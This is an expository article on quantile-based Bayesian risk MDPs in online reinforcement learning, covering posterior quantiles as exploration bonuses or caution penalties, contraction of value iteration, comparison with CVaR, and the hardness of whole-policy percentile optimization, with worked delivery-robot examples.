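# Posterior quantiles as a control on caution and exploration in online reinforcement learning

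## Learning to act in an environment one does not know

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which an agent, usually a program or a robot, acts repeatedly, receives rewards and learns from experience how to act well. In most such problems, the agent does not know at first how its environment responds to its actions. A Bayesian agent represents this uncertainty as a probability distribution over the environments it might be in, and updates the distribution as it makes observations. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, give two main reasons for this approach: the agent can account for its own uncertainty when choosing an action, and its designers can build in what they already know.

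An agent with a probability distribution over possible environments must still choose how to score an action that would do well in some of them and badly in others. The usual method is to average. Another is to use a quantile, scoring the action at a level it would exceed with, say, 90% probability, or with only 10%. The 90% score is pessimistic and steers the agent away from actions it knows little about, while the 10% score is optimistic and draws the agent towards them. Song, Wang and Zhou (2026) build a learning algorithm on this idea in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*. Their work follows Wang and Zhou (2025), *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, which used an average over the bad outcomes instead of a quantile.

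### States, actions and values

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of repeated choice. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a transition kernel $P(s' \mid s,a)$, which gives the probability that the next state is $s'$. These probabilities depend on the present state and action only, however the agent got there. A policy $\pi$ assigns an action to every state. The return is the sum of all future rewards, with a reward $t$ steps ahead counting for only $\gamma^t$ of its face value, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Because transitions are random, the return is random too, and the value of a policy is its mean:

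$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

Suppose a delivery robot is at a depot and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.5$, which is lower than usual but keeps the arithmetic short. The robot can do local work, which gives a reward of 2 and leaves it at the depot, or go on a tour, which gives no reward at first. With probability $p$ the tour leads to a busy site, where the robot receives a reward of 10, and otherwise to an empty one, where it receives nothing. From either site it returns to the depot on the next step. Always working locally has a value of 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4.

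For touring it is easier to use the Bellman equation, which splits a value into the immediate reward and the discounted value of wherever the agent lands:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = r(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\, V^{\pi}(s').$$

At the depot, the value $V$ of always touring satisfies $V = 0.5\,[\,p(10 + 0.5V) + (1-p)(0.5V)\,]$, so $V = 20p/3$. If $p$ is 0.75, touring is worth 5, which is more than local work. The two have equal value at $p = 0.6$.

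For the best policy, the right-hand side takes the maximum over actions, and the solution is the optimal value function $V^*$. Computing the right-hand side once for every state is called a Bellman backup. Repeating the backup from any starting guess converges to $V^*$, because each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. A robot that knew $p$ could therefore compute the best policy without leaving the depot.

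### Learning while acting

In online reinforcement learning, the agent gathers its data in the same environment in which its rewards count, so every action affects both its reward and what it observes next. A robot that does not know $p$ has to take tours to learn about it. Each tour gives the robot one more observation bearing on $p$, while local work earns a reward of 2 but gives no such observation.

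Regret is the usual measure of the resulting loss. *EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025), a paper on Bayesian exploration, defines the per-step regret at time $t$ as $V^*(s_t) - V^{\pi_t}(s_t)$, the best value attainable from the present state minus the value of the agent's current policy. Regret is the sum of these gaps over time. If $p$ is 0.75, a robot that keeps to local work has a gap of 5 − 4 = 1 at every step, and a regret of $T$ after $T$ steps. If regret grows in proportion to $T$, the learner never closes the gap. If it grows more slowly, for instance like $\sqrt{T}$, the average gap per step goes to zero. Song and colleagues use Bayesian regret, which also averages over the environments that the prior allows. They acknowledge that a bound on this average is a weaker guarantee than one that holds in each environment separately.

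For the agent's beliefs about the transition kernel, Song and colleagues use the Dirichlet distribution. The unknown next-state probabilities for one state and action form a vector $p$ of nonnegative numbers that sum to 1. A Dirichlet distribution over such vectors has a positive parameter $\phi(s')$ for each possible next state, and a density proportional to $\prod_{s'} p(s')^{\phi(s')-1}$. By Bayes' rule, observing one transition to $s'$ multiplies this density by $p(s')$, which simply raises that exponent by one. So the posterior, the distribution after the data, is again a Dirichlet, and updating it amounts to counting:

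$$\phi_N(s,a,s') = \phi_0(s,a,s') + N(s,a,s'),$$

where $N(s,a,s')$ is the number of observed transitions from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$. With no prior information a common choice is $\phi_0 = 1$ throughout, which gives every probability vector the same density. The posterior mean of each probability is its parameter divided by the sum of the parameters. Song and colleagues treat the rewards as known and keep an independent Dirichlet for each pair of state and action, so that data about one action carry no information about any other.

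Suppose the robot knows that a tour ends at one of the two sites, and starts from parameters (1, 1). After eight tours, six of them to the busy site, the parameters are (7, 3) and the mean of $p$ is 0.70. After eighty tours in the same proportion, the parameters are (61, 21) and the mean is 0.74, and the distribution of $p$ is much narrower.

In principle, a Bayesian agent could plan for its own learning. *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* (2012) describes how to do this with a Bayes-adaptive MDP, in which the counts become part of the state, so a tour changes both the robot's position and its beliefs. Solving this MDP would determine how much exploration is worthwhile under the prior. But the number of possible beliefs is typically far too large, as Ma and Lee note. It takes less computation to hold the posterior fixed while planning, act for a while,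 update the counts and plan again.

Because that shortcut keeps the posterior fixed, the value it assigns to an action leaves out the benefit of what the agent would learn from it, and the incentive to explore has to come from somewhere else. One source is posterior sampling, in which the agent draws one environment from the posterior and acts optimally for it, and another is the use of a high posterior quantile.

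### Quantiles and tail averages

For a random quantity $X$ and a level $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the $\alpha$-quantile is the smallest number that $X$ stays at or below with probability at least $\alpha$:

$$\rho^{\alpha}(X) = \inf\{z : \mathbb{P}(X \le z) \ge \alpha\}.$$

In finance, this quantile is called value at risk (VaR). The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the average of the outcomes at or below that quantile. The quantile depends on where the bad tail begins, while CVaR also depends on how bad the outcomes in the tail are. An average over the lower tail can at most equal the ordinary mean, which happens when the tail includes every outcome. This kind of CVaR therefore has no optimistic settings, whereas a quantile can be well above the mean.

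Touring is worth $20p/3$, so the robot's beliefs about $p$ after eight tours determine its beliefs about the value of touring. The mean value is 4.7, the 0.1-quantile about 3.4, the CVaR at level 0.1 about 2.9, and the 0.9-quantile about 5.8. Local work is worth 4 for certain. A robot that scores touring by its mean or 0.9-quantile therefore goes on tour, while one that uses the 0.1-quantile or the CVaR stays at the depot.

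Throughout, $X$ is something good, a reward or a value, and a low $\alpha$ means caution. Wang and Zhou reverse the scale for $\alpha$. They define CVaR at level $\alpha$ as $\mathbb{E}[X \mid X \le \mathrm{VaR}_{1-\alpha}(X)]$, where $\mathrm{VaR}_{\beta}$ is the $\beta$-quantile, so their level $\alpha$ corresponds to $1-\alpha$ here. For example, their 0.9 averages over the worst 10% of cases and corresponds to 0.1 here. Their measure is most cautious near 1 and becomes the plain mean as $\alpha$ goes to 0. Authors who model risk as a large loss put the bad tail on the right, so a CVaR taken from another paper needs the same check.

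### Chance and missing knowledge

A quantile needs a distribution, and reinforcement learning has two that are easy to confuse. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) carefully distinguish them in *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

Even if the robot knows that $p$ is exactly 0.75, its return from touring is still random. If the first tour ends at the empty site, the return cannot exceed 1.67, and if it ends at the busy site, the return is at least 5. This randomness is called aleatoric uncertainty, or chance, and no amount of data removes it.

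Now suppose the robot does not know $p$. For any given $p$ the expected return is a single number, because the expectation averages over the luck of individual tours. The robot is uncertain about that number because it does not know $p$. This uncertainty is epistemic, and more data reduce it. Luis and colleagues explain that one can sample from the resulting distribution of expected returns by drawing a transition kernel from the posterior and computing the policy's value under it.

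| Distribution, for always touring | 0.1-quantile | Mean | 0.9-quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return, with $p$ = 0.75 known | 1.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| Posterior of the value after 8 tours | 3.4 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Posterior of the value after 80 tours | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.4 |

The term "value distribution" has added to the confusion. The founding work of distributional reinforcement learning, a large field whose methods learn the whole distribution of returns, used the term for that distribution, whereas *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (2023) reserves it for the epistemic kind. According to a lemma in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an agent that samples from the return distribution as though it were a posterior can make arbitrarily bad decisions. In the robot example, let $p$ be 0.3, and suppose a million tours have established that touring is worth 2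 on average, against 4 for local work. A return drawn at random for touring still exceeds 4 in 30% of cases, so a robot that acted on such draws would go on touring 30% of the time forever.

Work on quantile MDPs seeks the policy that maximizes a chosen quantile of the distribution of total discounted reward. *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm that learns this policy from sampled transitions, without a model of the environment. The best policy may depend on the whole history, not just the present state, because the quantile level that matters for the rest of the run changes with what has happened so far. The algorithm's recursion therefore tracks a quantile level along with the state.

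*Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives* (Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) studies the same kind of objective when the agent must also keep its regret low. Its algorithm, UCB-QRL, keeps a set of transition kernels compatible with the data and plans for the one that allows the highest quantile of the return. The set represents what the agent does not know about the environment, while the quantile still refers to the randomness of the return.

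Such quantiles can jump when $p$ changes slightly. If $p$ is 0.75, the 0.25-quantile of the robot's return is 1.67; at $p = 0.76$ it is above 5, so a tiny error in the estimate can change the objective threefold. Because of this, the regret bound for UCB-QRL includes a factor that grows exponentially in the number of steps per episode. In a sequel titled *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives*, Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian (2026) average over nearby lower quantiles during planning and obtain a bound whose growing part is only quadratic in that number. They also prove that computing the exact quantile is PP-hard even for a fixed policy in an MDP with two states and one action, which makes a fast general method very unlikely.

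*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) optimises the CVaR of the total return in a Bayes-adaptive MDP. The resulting policy guards against both randomness in the environment and the agent's uncertainty about how the environment works.

In the quantile Bayesian risk MDPs of Song and colleagues, and in everything that follows here, the quantile is taken over the posterior on transition kernels. Under each kernel, the agent takes an ordinary expectation over chance. A robot that uses $\alpha = 0.1$ and knows that $p$ is 0.75 will therefore go touring, even though one tour in four ends at the empty site. Safe exploration differs because it concerns dangers in the true environment, where an action may be harmful however well the agent knows its consequences.

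### Why no single level suits the whole of learning

Song and colleagues start from a conflict between caution and exploration that changes as data come in. Early on, the agent's estimates rest on few observations, and the policy that looks best under those estimates can do badly in practice. The researchers have in mind settings where trial and error is expensive and interactions are few, such as public health interventions and inventory management. Suppose $p$ is really 0.3 and the robot's first tour finds the busy site. The posterior mean of $p$ is now two thirds, so the estimated value of touring is 4.4. A robot that goes by the mean keeps touring until the counts lower the mean enough to change its decision, with a gap of 2 each time it decides at the depot. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimated value of touring after the same observation is 2.1, and the robot sensibly stays in.

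The balance shifts later, when the agent knows most of its frequent actions well and the remaining uncertainty is about actions it has seldom tried, one of which may be the best. Caution keeps it away from these actions. Suppose $p$ is 0.75 and the cautious robot has made eight tours, six of them successful. It scores touring at 3.4, below the 4 it gets from local work, so it stays at the depot. Local work adds nothing to the counts, so the score never changes and the robot keeps losing 1 per step.

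## How the quantile enters the value of an action

In the examples so far, the robot scored touring by a quantile of the value of touring forever. This is easy when only one probability is unknown. In a larger MDP, each state-action pair has its own unknown probabilities, and the value of a policy depends on many of them at once. Song and colleagues therefore take the quantile inside the Bellman backup, one step at a time. This makes their model a Bayesian risk MDP (BR-MDP), an MDP whose backup applies a risk measure to the posterior over transition kernels. A risk measure, such as a quantile or CVaR, turns an uncertain quantity into a single number.

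### The quantile Bellman backup

To back up action $a$ in state $s$, the agent needs a current estimate $V$ of the value of every state, and its Dirichlet posterior, with parameters $\phi(s,a)$, over the next-state probabilities. Each probability vector $P$ that the posterior allows gives one expected next-state value,

$$P^{\top}V = \sum_{s'} P(s')\,V(s'),$$

which is an ordinary average over chance. Because the agent does not know $P$, it has a whole distribution of these averages. It takes the $\alpha$-quantile of that distribution, multiplies it by the discount factor and adds the immediate reward. The value of a fixed policy $\pi$ in the quantile BR-MDP is the solution of

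$$V^{\pi}_{\phi,\alpha}(s) = r(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma\, \rho^{\alpha}_{\phi(s,\pi(s))}\big(P^{\top}V^{\pi}_{\phi,\alpha}\big),$$

where the subscript on $\rho^{\alpha}$ shows which posterior $P$ comes from. For the best policy, the agent takes the maximum over actions:

$$V^{*}_{\phi,\alpha}(s) = \max_{a}\Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \rho^{\alpha}_{\phi(s,a)}\big(P^{\top}V^{*}_{\phi,\alpha}\big)\Big\}.$$

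These are the usual Bellman equations with a posterior quantile in place of the expectation under the true kernel.

Suppose an action leads to one of two states, worth 10 and 0. The agent has tried it four times and reached the good state twice. If its Dirichlet prior had parameters (1, 1), its posterior for the probability $p$ of the good state is now Beta(3, 3), the two-outcome form of a Dirichlet with parameters (3, 3). The expected next-state value is $10p$, which has a 0.1-quantile of about 2.5, a median of 5 and a 0.9-quantile of about 7.5.

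Suppose a second action has the same immediate reward and leads to a state that the agent knows is worth 4.5. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the agent compares 2.5 with 4.5 and takes the second action. At 0.5 and 0.9, it takes the uncertain one.

The switch comes at $\alpha \approx 0.41$, the posterior probability that $10p$ is 4.5 or less, because by the definition of a quantile, $\rho^{\alpha}(X) > c$ exactly when $\mathbb{P}(X \le c) < \alpha$. So when the alternative is known, the agent takes the uncertain action if the probability that it is no better than the alternative is below $\alpha$. "No better" refers to the expected next-state value, since a single try may well end in the bad state even if $p$ is high. This reading of $\alpha$ no longer applies when both actions are uncertain, because the agent computes a quantile for each action separately and does not compute the probability that one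 is better than the other.

An agent gains nothing in a BR-MDP by choosing its actions at random. Wang and Zhou (2023), in *Bayesian Risk-Averse Q-Learning with Streaming Observations*, prove this for a family of risk measures that includes the quantile. For a randomized policy, their backup scores each action separately and then averages the scores, and the average cannot exceed the highest score. The agent can therefore restrict itself to policies that assign one fixed action to each state.

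### Why value iteration still converges

The ordinary Bellman backup averages next-state values, and averages are easy to handle because they are linear. Quantiles are not linear, since the quantile of a sum generally differs from the sum of the quantiles. But the proof of convergence needs only two weaker properties, monotonicity and translation, both of which Song and colleagues list for the quantile. Monotonicity means that if $X \ge Y$ in every case, then $\rho^{\alpha}(X) \ge \rho^{\alpha}(Y)$. Translation means that adding a constant $c$ to $X$ adds $c$ to its quantile.

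Take two estimates $V$ and $U$ of the value function that differ by at most $d$ in any state. Under any single kernel, the expected next-state values also differ by at most $d$, so $P^{\top}V \le P^{\top}U + d$ for every $P$. Monotonicity and then translation give

$$\rho^{\alpha}(P^{\top}V) \;\le\; \rho^{\alpha}(P^{\top}U + d) \;=\; \rho^{\alpha}(P^{\top}U) + d.$$

The same argument works with $V$ and $U$ exchanged, so the two quantiles differ by at most $d$. Discounting reduces this to $\gamma d$. If the score of every action changes by at most $\gamma d$, so does the highest score, and taking the maximum does no harm. Writing $\mathcal{T}$ for the backup and $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ for the largest absolute value over all states, we have

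$$\|\mathcal{T}V - \mathcal{T}U\|_\infty \le \gamma\, \|V - U\|_\infty .$$

A map with this property is a contraction, so it has exactly one fixed point, and applying the map repeatedly converges to that point from any starting guess. Each pass of value iteration therefore multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$, as in an ordinary MDP.

Suppose the delivery robot has made four tours, two of them to the busy site, so that its posterior for $p$ is again Beta(3, 3). With $\alpha = 0.9$ and all values starting at zero, the depot's value over the first six passes is 2.0, 3.8, 4.3, 4.7, 4.8 and 4.9, and it converges to 5.0. Local work looks best on the first pass, because the reward at the busy site has not yet reached the depot's value, but touring looks best from the second pass on. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the depot's value is 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and so on, converging to 4, the value of local work.

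In the algorithm of Song and colleagues, each new round of planning starts from the value function of the previous round, and iteration stops at a set tolerance or after a maximum number of passes. Because of contraction, the remaining error is at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the change made by the last pass. For the robot, with $\gamma = 0.5$, the error is no larger than that change. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the error can be 99 times the change, so the tolerance has to be much stricter to guarantee the same accuracy.

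The limit depends on the posterior and on $\alpha$. More passes remove the computational error, but bringing the result closer to the value in the true environment requires more data.

### A bonus or a penalty at each step

To see what the quantile does to a decision, Song and colleagues compare it with the expectation the agent would use if it knew the true kernel $P^c$. They define the one-step adjustment as the difference:

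$$b^{\alpha}_{\phi(s,a)}(V) = \rho^{\alpha}_{\phi(s,a)}(P^{\top}V) - \mathbb{E}_{P^c_{s,a}}[V(s')].$$

The score of an action is then

$$r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{P^c_{s,a}}[V(s')] + \gamma\, b^{\alpha}_{\phi(s,a)}(V),$$

which is the correct backup plus a discounted adjustment. The agent cannot compute the adjustment, since it does not know $P^c$, but it can say how likely each sign is. From its point of view the true kernel is a draw from the posterior, and such a draw falls at or below the $\alpha$-quantile with probability at least $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.9$ the adjustment is therefore zero or positive with at least 90% posterior probability, and it acts as a bonus for the action. At $\alpha = 0.1$, with a continuous posterior such as the Beta, it is negative with 90% probability and acts as a penalty.

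A high level makes a bonus likely but doesn't guarantee one. In the example with next-state values of 0 and 10, if the true $p$ is 0.5, the adjustments at levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are about −2.5, 0 and +2.5. If the true $p$ is 0.8, even the 0.9-quantile of 7.5 is below the true expectation of 8.

The adjustment is the sum of two parts. The first is the quantile minus the posterior mean, which the agent can compute and $\alpha$ controls. The second is the posterior mean minus the true expectation, which is the error of the estimate and is present at every $\alpha$. When $p = 0.8$ and $\alpha = 0.9$, the first part is +2.5 and the second is −3.

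The part that $\alpha$ controls grows with the spread of the posterior. For an action the agent has never tried, the parameters are still (1, 1), and the 0.1- and 0.9-quantiles of $10p$ are 1 and 9, each 4 away from the mean. After four tries the distance is 2.5, and it shrinks further with more data. The choice of $\alpha$ therefore affects unfamiliar actions most, penalizing them when $\alpha$ is low and favouring them when it is high.

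Uncertainty about $p$ affects an action's value only to the extent that the next states differ in value. If the two states are worth 9 and 10 instead of 0 and 10, the same Beta(3, 3) posterior gives quantiles of 9.25 and 9.75, each 0.25 from the mean. If an agent values all the possible next states about equally, not knowing which one an action leads to makes it neither avoid nor seek that action.

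The quantile also depends on the prior. Suppose an untried action has ten possible next states, one worth 10 and the rest worth 0, and all ten Dirichlet parameters equal 1. The mean next-state value is 1 and the 0.9-quantile is only 2.3, compared with 9 when there were two possible next states. With ten states, this prior already makes a high probability for any particular state very unlikely, even though setting every parameter to 1 looks neutral, so a level of 0.9 can produce correspondingly little optimism.

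The median is not always neutral either. It equals the mean for Beta(3, 3), which is symmetric. After a single success, however, the posterior is Beta(2, 1), and the median next-state value is 7.1 while the mean is 6.7. After a single failure, the median is 2.9 and the mean is 3.3. With so few data, a first result changes the agent's value estimate slightly more if it uses $\alpha = 0.5$ than if it uses the mean.

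An adjustment at one state also changes the values of the states that lead to it. For the robot at $\alpha = 0.9$, with a true $p$ of 0.5, the discounted adjustment for one tour is about 1.3. The robot returns to the depot every two steps, and each tour adds a quarter as much as the one before. In total, the adjustments raise the value of touring by 1.7, from 3.3 to 5.0, enough to make the robot prefer touring to local work.

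Song and colleagues compare a positive adjustment with the exploration bonus in UCBVI-γ, an algorithm that adds an explicit term to the value of each action. Designers of such algorithms derive this term from concentration inequalities, which bound the likely error of an estimate based on a given number of observations. In the quantile BR-MDP, the bonus comes from the posterior, and lowering $\alpha$ can turn it into a penalty.

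### From single decisions to online learning

The idea of applying a risk measure to a posterior began outside reinforcement learning. Enlu Zhou and Wei Xie proposed Bayesian risk optimization in 2015, for problems with a single decision, such as how much stock to order when past sales are the only guide to demand. Wu, Zhu and Zhou (2016), in *A Bayesian Risk Approach to Data-driven Stochastic Optimization*, developed the theory. They describe two common ways of making such a decision. One is to estimate the unknown distribution and treat the estimate as correct. The other, distributionally robust optimization, is to choose a set of plausible distributions and prepare for the worst of them, which can lead to very conservative decisions if the set is badly chosen. Bayesian risk optimization lies between the two. In terms of rewards, it solves

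$$\max_x\; \rho_{\theta}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \theta}[h(x,\xi)]\big),$$

where $x$ is the decision, $h$ its reward, $\xi$ the chance element (demand, for instance) and $\theta$ the unknown parameter of its distribution. The expectation is over chance and the risk measure $\rho$ over the posterior for $\theta$, just as in the quantile backup.

Zhou and Xie considered four choices for $\rho$: the mean, the mean combined with a multiple of the variance, the quantile and CVaR. Wu and colleagues showed how each behaves with a lot of data. For the quantile and CVaR, the objective is then approximately the posterior mean plus or minus a multiple of the half-width of a confidence interval for the true objective. The approximation can be good even with little data. In the Beta(3, 3) example, a normal distribution with the same mean and variance has 0.1- and 0.9-quantiles of 2.6 and 7.4, close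 to the exact 2.5 and 7.5. Wu and colleagues also connected the extreme quantile with the worst case. Applied to rewards and a Dirichlet posterior, their result means that as $\alpha$ goes to 0, the agent comes to assume that every action leads to the worst possible next state.

Lin, Ren and Zhou (2022), in *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes*, extended the method to sequences of decisions over a fixed number of stages. As in a Bayes-adaptive MDP, the posterior $\mu$ is part of the state, and the value at stage $t$, again in terms of rewards, is

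$$V_t(s,\mu) = \max_a\, \rho_{\mu}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\theta}[\,r + V_{t+1}(s',\mu')\,]\big),$$

where $\mu'$ is the posterior after the agent has observed the result of its action. Applying the risk measure afresh at every stage makes the criterion nested, and Lin and colleagues chose it for the sake of time consistency: a policy that is optimal at the start remains optimal at every later stage, whatever the agent has observed by then. A single risk measure on the total cost does not ensure this. The price of their formulation is computational, because the number of posteriors the agent might reach grows exponentially with the number of stages. For CVaR they developed an approximation, which they tried on a betting problem and an inventory problem.

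Wang and Zhou removed the posterior from the state in their 2023 paper. Their agent plans over an infinite horizon with the posterior held fixed, and replans when new data arrive. This makes the problem much smaller, and the best policy depends only on the physical state. But the agent can no longer favour an action for what it would reveal, as it can in the formulation of Lin and colleagues. Any incentive to explore in the quantile BR-MDP therefore has to come from the level $\alpha$.

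The 2023 paper also contains the general contraction theorem and an algorithm based on Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state by gradual correction. The agent trains in a simulator built from its posterior, while batches of real data come in from a policy it does not control. Wang and Zhou prove that the estimates converge to the best values for whatever posterior the data lead to. If every action in every state keeps occurring in the data, these are the best values in the true environment. In a coin-guessing game and an inventory problem, the quantile and CVaR versions had a lower average value than the posterior-mean version, but their results varied less. The researchers also fixed the data in the inventory problem and tested the policies under different levels of demand. The cautious versions did better than the risk-neutral one when average demand was below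 3 units per period, which is harder for the warehouse.

The agent in that work did not need to explore, because the real data came from elsewhere. In 2025, Wang and Zhou let the agent collect its own data and used CVaR as the risk measure. In 2026, Song and colleagues returned to the quantile and used the upper half of its range as well as the lower.

### Quantile or CVaR

Risk theorists generally prefer CVaR to the quantile because only CVaR is coherent. A coherent risk measure is monotone, respects translation, scales with its argument and is subadditive, meaning that the risk of two costs together is never greater than the sum of their separate risks. For rewards the inequality is reversed, so the measure must rate a sum at least as highly as the total of its ratings for the parts. Suppose two independent rewards are each 0 with probability 0.08 and 10 otherwise. The 0.1-quantile of each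 is 10, because the probability of 0 is below 0.1. Their sum is less than 20 with probability 0.15, so its 0.1-quantile is 10, which violates the condition because the separate quantiles add up to 20. The CVaR at level 0.1 is 2 for each reward and 9.4 for the sum, which satisfies it.

The quantile's lack of subadditivity does not affect the convergence of value iteration, which never uses that property. In 2023 Wang and Zhou left the property out of their conditions so that the quantile would satisfy them. The lack of subadditivity does have drawbacks for computation and interpretation. A coherent risk measure is equivalent to a worst case over a set of distributions, which links CVaR to robust optimization, and the approximation that Lin and colleagues developed relies on the convexity of CVaR.

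A more practical weakness of the quantile is that it ignores how bad the tail is. Suppose the posterior gives 92% probability to kernels under which an action has an expected next-state value of 5, and 8% to kernels under which it has one of −100. The 0.1-quantile is 5, and it would still be 5 if the −100 were −1,000. The CVaR at level 0.1 is −79. If the probability of the bad kernels rises from 8% to 10%, the quantile drops from 5 to −100 at once. An agent that uses a quantile for protection is therefore exposed to any disaster whose posterior probability is below $\alpha$, however large. With a smooth posterior the difference is much smaller, as the Beta(3, 3) example shows:

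| Level α | Quantile of next-state value | CVaR of next-state value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 4.6 |
| approaching 1 | 10 | 5.0 |

The bottom of the table matters most for online learning, because there CVaR rises only to the posterior mean of 5, while the quantile rises to 10. An agent that uses CVaR chooses the uncertain action over the known alternative worth 4.5 only at levels above about 0.85, and never chooses it over a known alternative worth 5 or more. Wu and colleagues had already noted that changing the quantile level can move a decision-maker from excessive optimism to strong risk aversion.

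Other measures can be optimistic too. The average over the best 10% of cases is 8.2 here, but an upper-tail average can never fall below the mean, so it has no cautious settings. A multiple of the variance could be added to the mean or subtracted from it, but Wu and colleagues point out that the result is not monotone, and the convergence argument depends on monotonicity. With the quantile, a single number sets either caution or optimism and the convergence argument still holds, but the quantile ignores how bad the worst cases are.

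## The quantile of one step and the quantile of the whole return

"The α-quantile of a policy's value" can mean two different numbers. To compute the whole-policy quantile, an agent draws complete transition kernels $P$ from its posterior, calculates the policy's value $V_P^{\pi}(s)$ under each one, and takes the α-quantile of these values. To compute the nested value, which comes from the quantile BR-MDP, the agent takes a new quantile in every backup.

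Delage and Mannor, in *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, proposed choosing policies by the whole-policy quantile, a rule they called the percentile criterion. For a start state $s_0$ it reads

$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\; y \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbb{P}_{\phi}\big(V_P^{\pi}(s_0) \ge y\big) \ge 1-\alpha .$$

The solution is a policy and a number $y$ such that, with posterior probability at least $1-\alpha$, the policy's expected return is $y$ or more. With $\alpha = 0.1$, this probability is at least 90%. A single run can still return less than $y$, because the expected return is an average over possible runs.

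The two methods give the same number for the delivery robot because its problem has one unknown probability, $p$, and the value of touring, $20p/3$, rises with $p$. Both methods therefore set $p$ to its $\alpha$-quantile, which gives 3.4 after eight tours at $\alpha = 0.1$. The two numbers generally differ when a policy passes through several states with unknown probabilities.

### Why the whole-policy quantile has no Bellman equation

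Suppose the robot gets a new route through two districts. In each district it finds a customer with some unknown probability, earns 10 if it does, and moves on. It found a customer on two of its four earlier visits to each district, so both probabilities have the posterior Beta(3, 3). The discount factor is close enough to 1 to ignore.

The expected earnings from each of the two districts have a 0.1-quantile of 2.47, but the 0.1-quantile of their total is 6.5, because the districts are unlikely both to be poor. A Bellman equation would add the two quantiles and value the route at 4.9. To calculate 6.5, the agent needs the whole distribution for each district, and a Bellman equation passes back only one number per state. Song and colleagues explain that the whole-policy quantile has no Bellman equation in general because quantiles are not additive.

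Other risk measures mostly have the same problem. In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) asked which risk measures, applied to the whole value of a policy, satisfy Bellman equations in every MDP of a broad class. They considered measures that are monotone and law-invariant (dependent only on the probability distribution of the value). They also distinguished static kernels, which are drawn once and kept, from resampled kernels, which are drawn again at every step. An agent that does not know its environment faces a static kernel. For static kernels, the only such measures that qualify, apart from constants, are the worst value and the best value that the posterior allows. For resampled kernels, the mean also qualifies.

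The proof starts from an MDP in which the Bellman equations force the measure to be additive over independent quantities. The two-district route shows that the quantile is not additive, and neither is CVaR. Monotone measures that are additive in this way are mixtures of entropic risk measures, which are built on the exponential function. The Bellman equations also require that doubling every value doubles the measure, and the proof eventually rules out everything except the minimum, the maximum and the mean.

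For static kernels, the mean does not satisfy the one-step backup equation, as a small example from the same paper shows. An agent receives a reward of 1 per step and stays in its state with an unknown probability $X$, uniform between 0 and 1; otherwise it moves to a state with no reward. With $\gamma = 0.5$, its value is $1/(1-X/2)$, which has a mean of 1.386. Applying one backup to that mean gives 1.347, because the backup treats the chance of staying and the value after staying as independent, although a high $X$ raises both. The quantile satisfies the equation here because only one probability is unknown. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the whole-policy quantile and the nested value are both 1.05.

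### Why the best policy is hard to find

The agent can easily estimate the whole-policy quantile of a given policy by sampling kernels, but searching over policies is hard. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report that Delage and Mannor proved the percentile problem NP-hard for general uncertainty in the transition probabilities. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. The result concerns general posteriors and does not by itself settle the case of independent Dirichlet posteriors, for which Song and colleagues say only that exact optimization remains difficult.

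*Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) attributes the main difficulty to the number of policies, whatever the risk measure. With 16 states and four actions there are about 4.3 billion deterministic policies, and without a Bellman equation the agent cannot choose the action in each state separately. The problem is NP-hard even for an agent that maximizes the average value over several candidate models. Exact methods used mixed-integer programs with binary variables for the policy, and according to Steimle's *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models* (2021), these had been limited to small MDPs. Benyamine and colleagues also list percentile optimization among the problems where the best policy may have to depend on the past as well as the present state.

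For Dirichlet posteriors, Delage and Mannor approximate the posterior mean of a policy's value by expanding it to second order in the errors of the transition probabilities, and choose the policy that maximizes this approximation. For $\alpha \le 0.5$, the chosen policy falls short of the best percentile policy by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{\alpha N^*}$, where $N^*$ is the smallest visit count of any state-action pair. This bound is of little help to an online learner, because $N^*$ is zero until the learner has tried every action in every state. The function they maximize also does not contain $\alpha$, so the method chooses the same policy whether the required certainty is 60% or 99%.

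Averaging over bad cases can be easier than optimizing one quantile. In 2012, Chen and Bowling proposed drawing $N$ MDPs from the posterior and averaging a policy's value over the $k$ worst. With suitable $k$ and $N$, this average comes close to the CVaR of the whole value. They treat the problem as a game against an opponent who picks the MDP, and solve it by counterfactual regret minimization, a method for games with hidden information. Their bound on the number of iterations grows with the square of the number of situations the agent can tell apart. That number can be very large if the agent remembers its whole history.

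### Bounds from sets of plausible kernels

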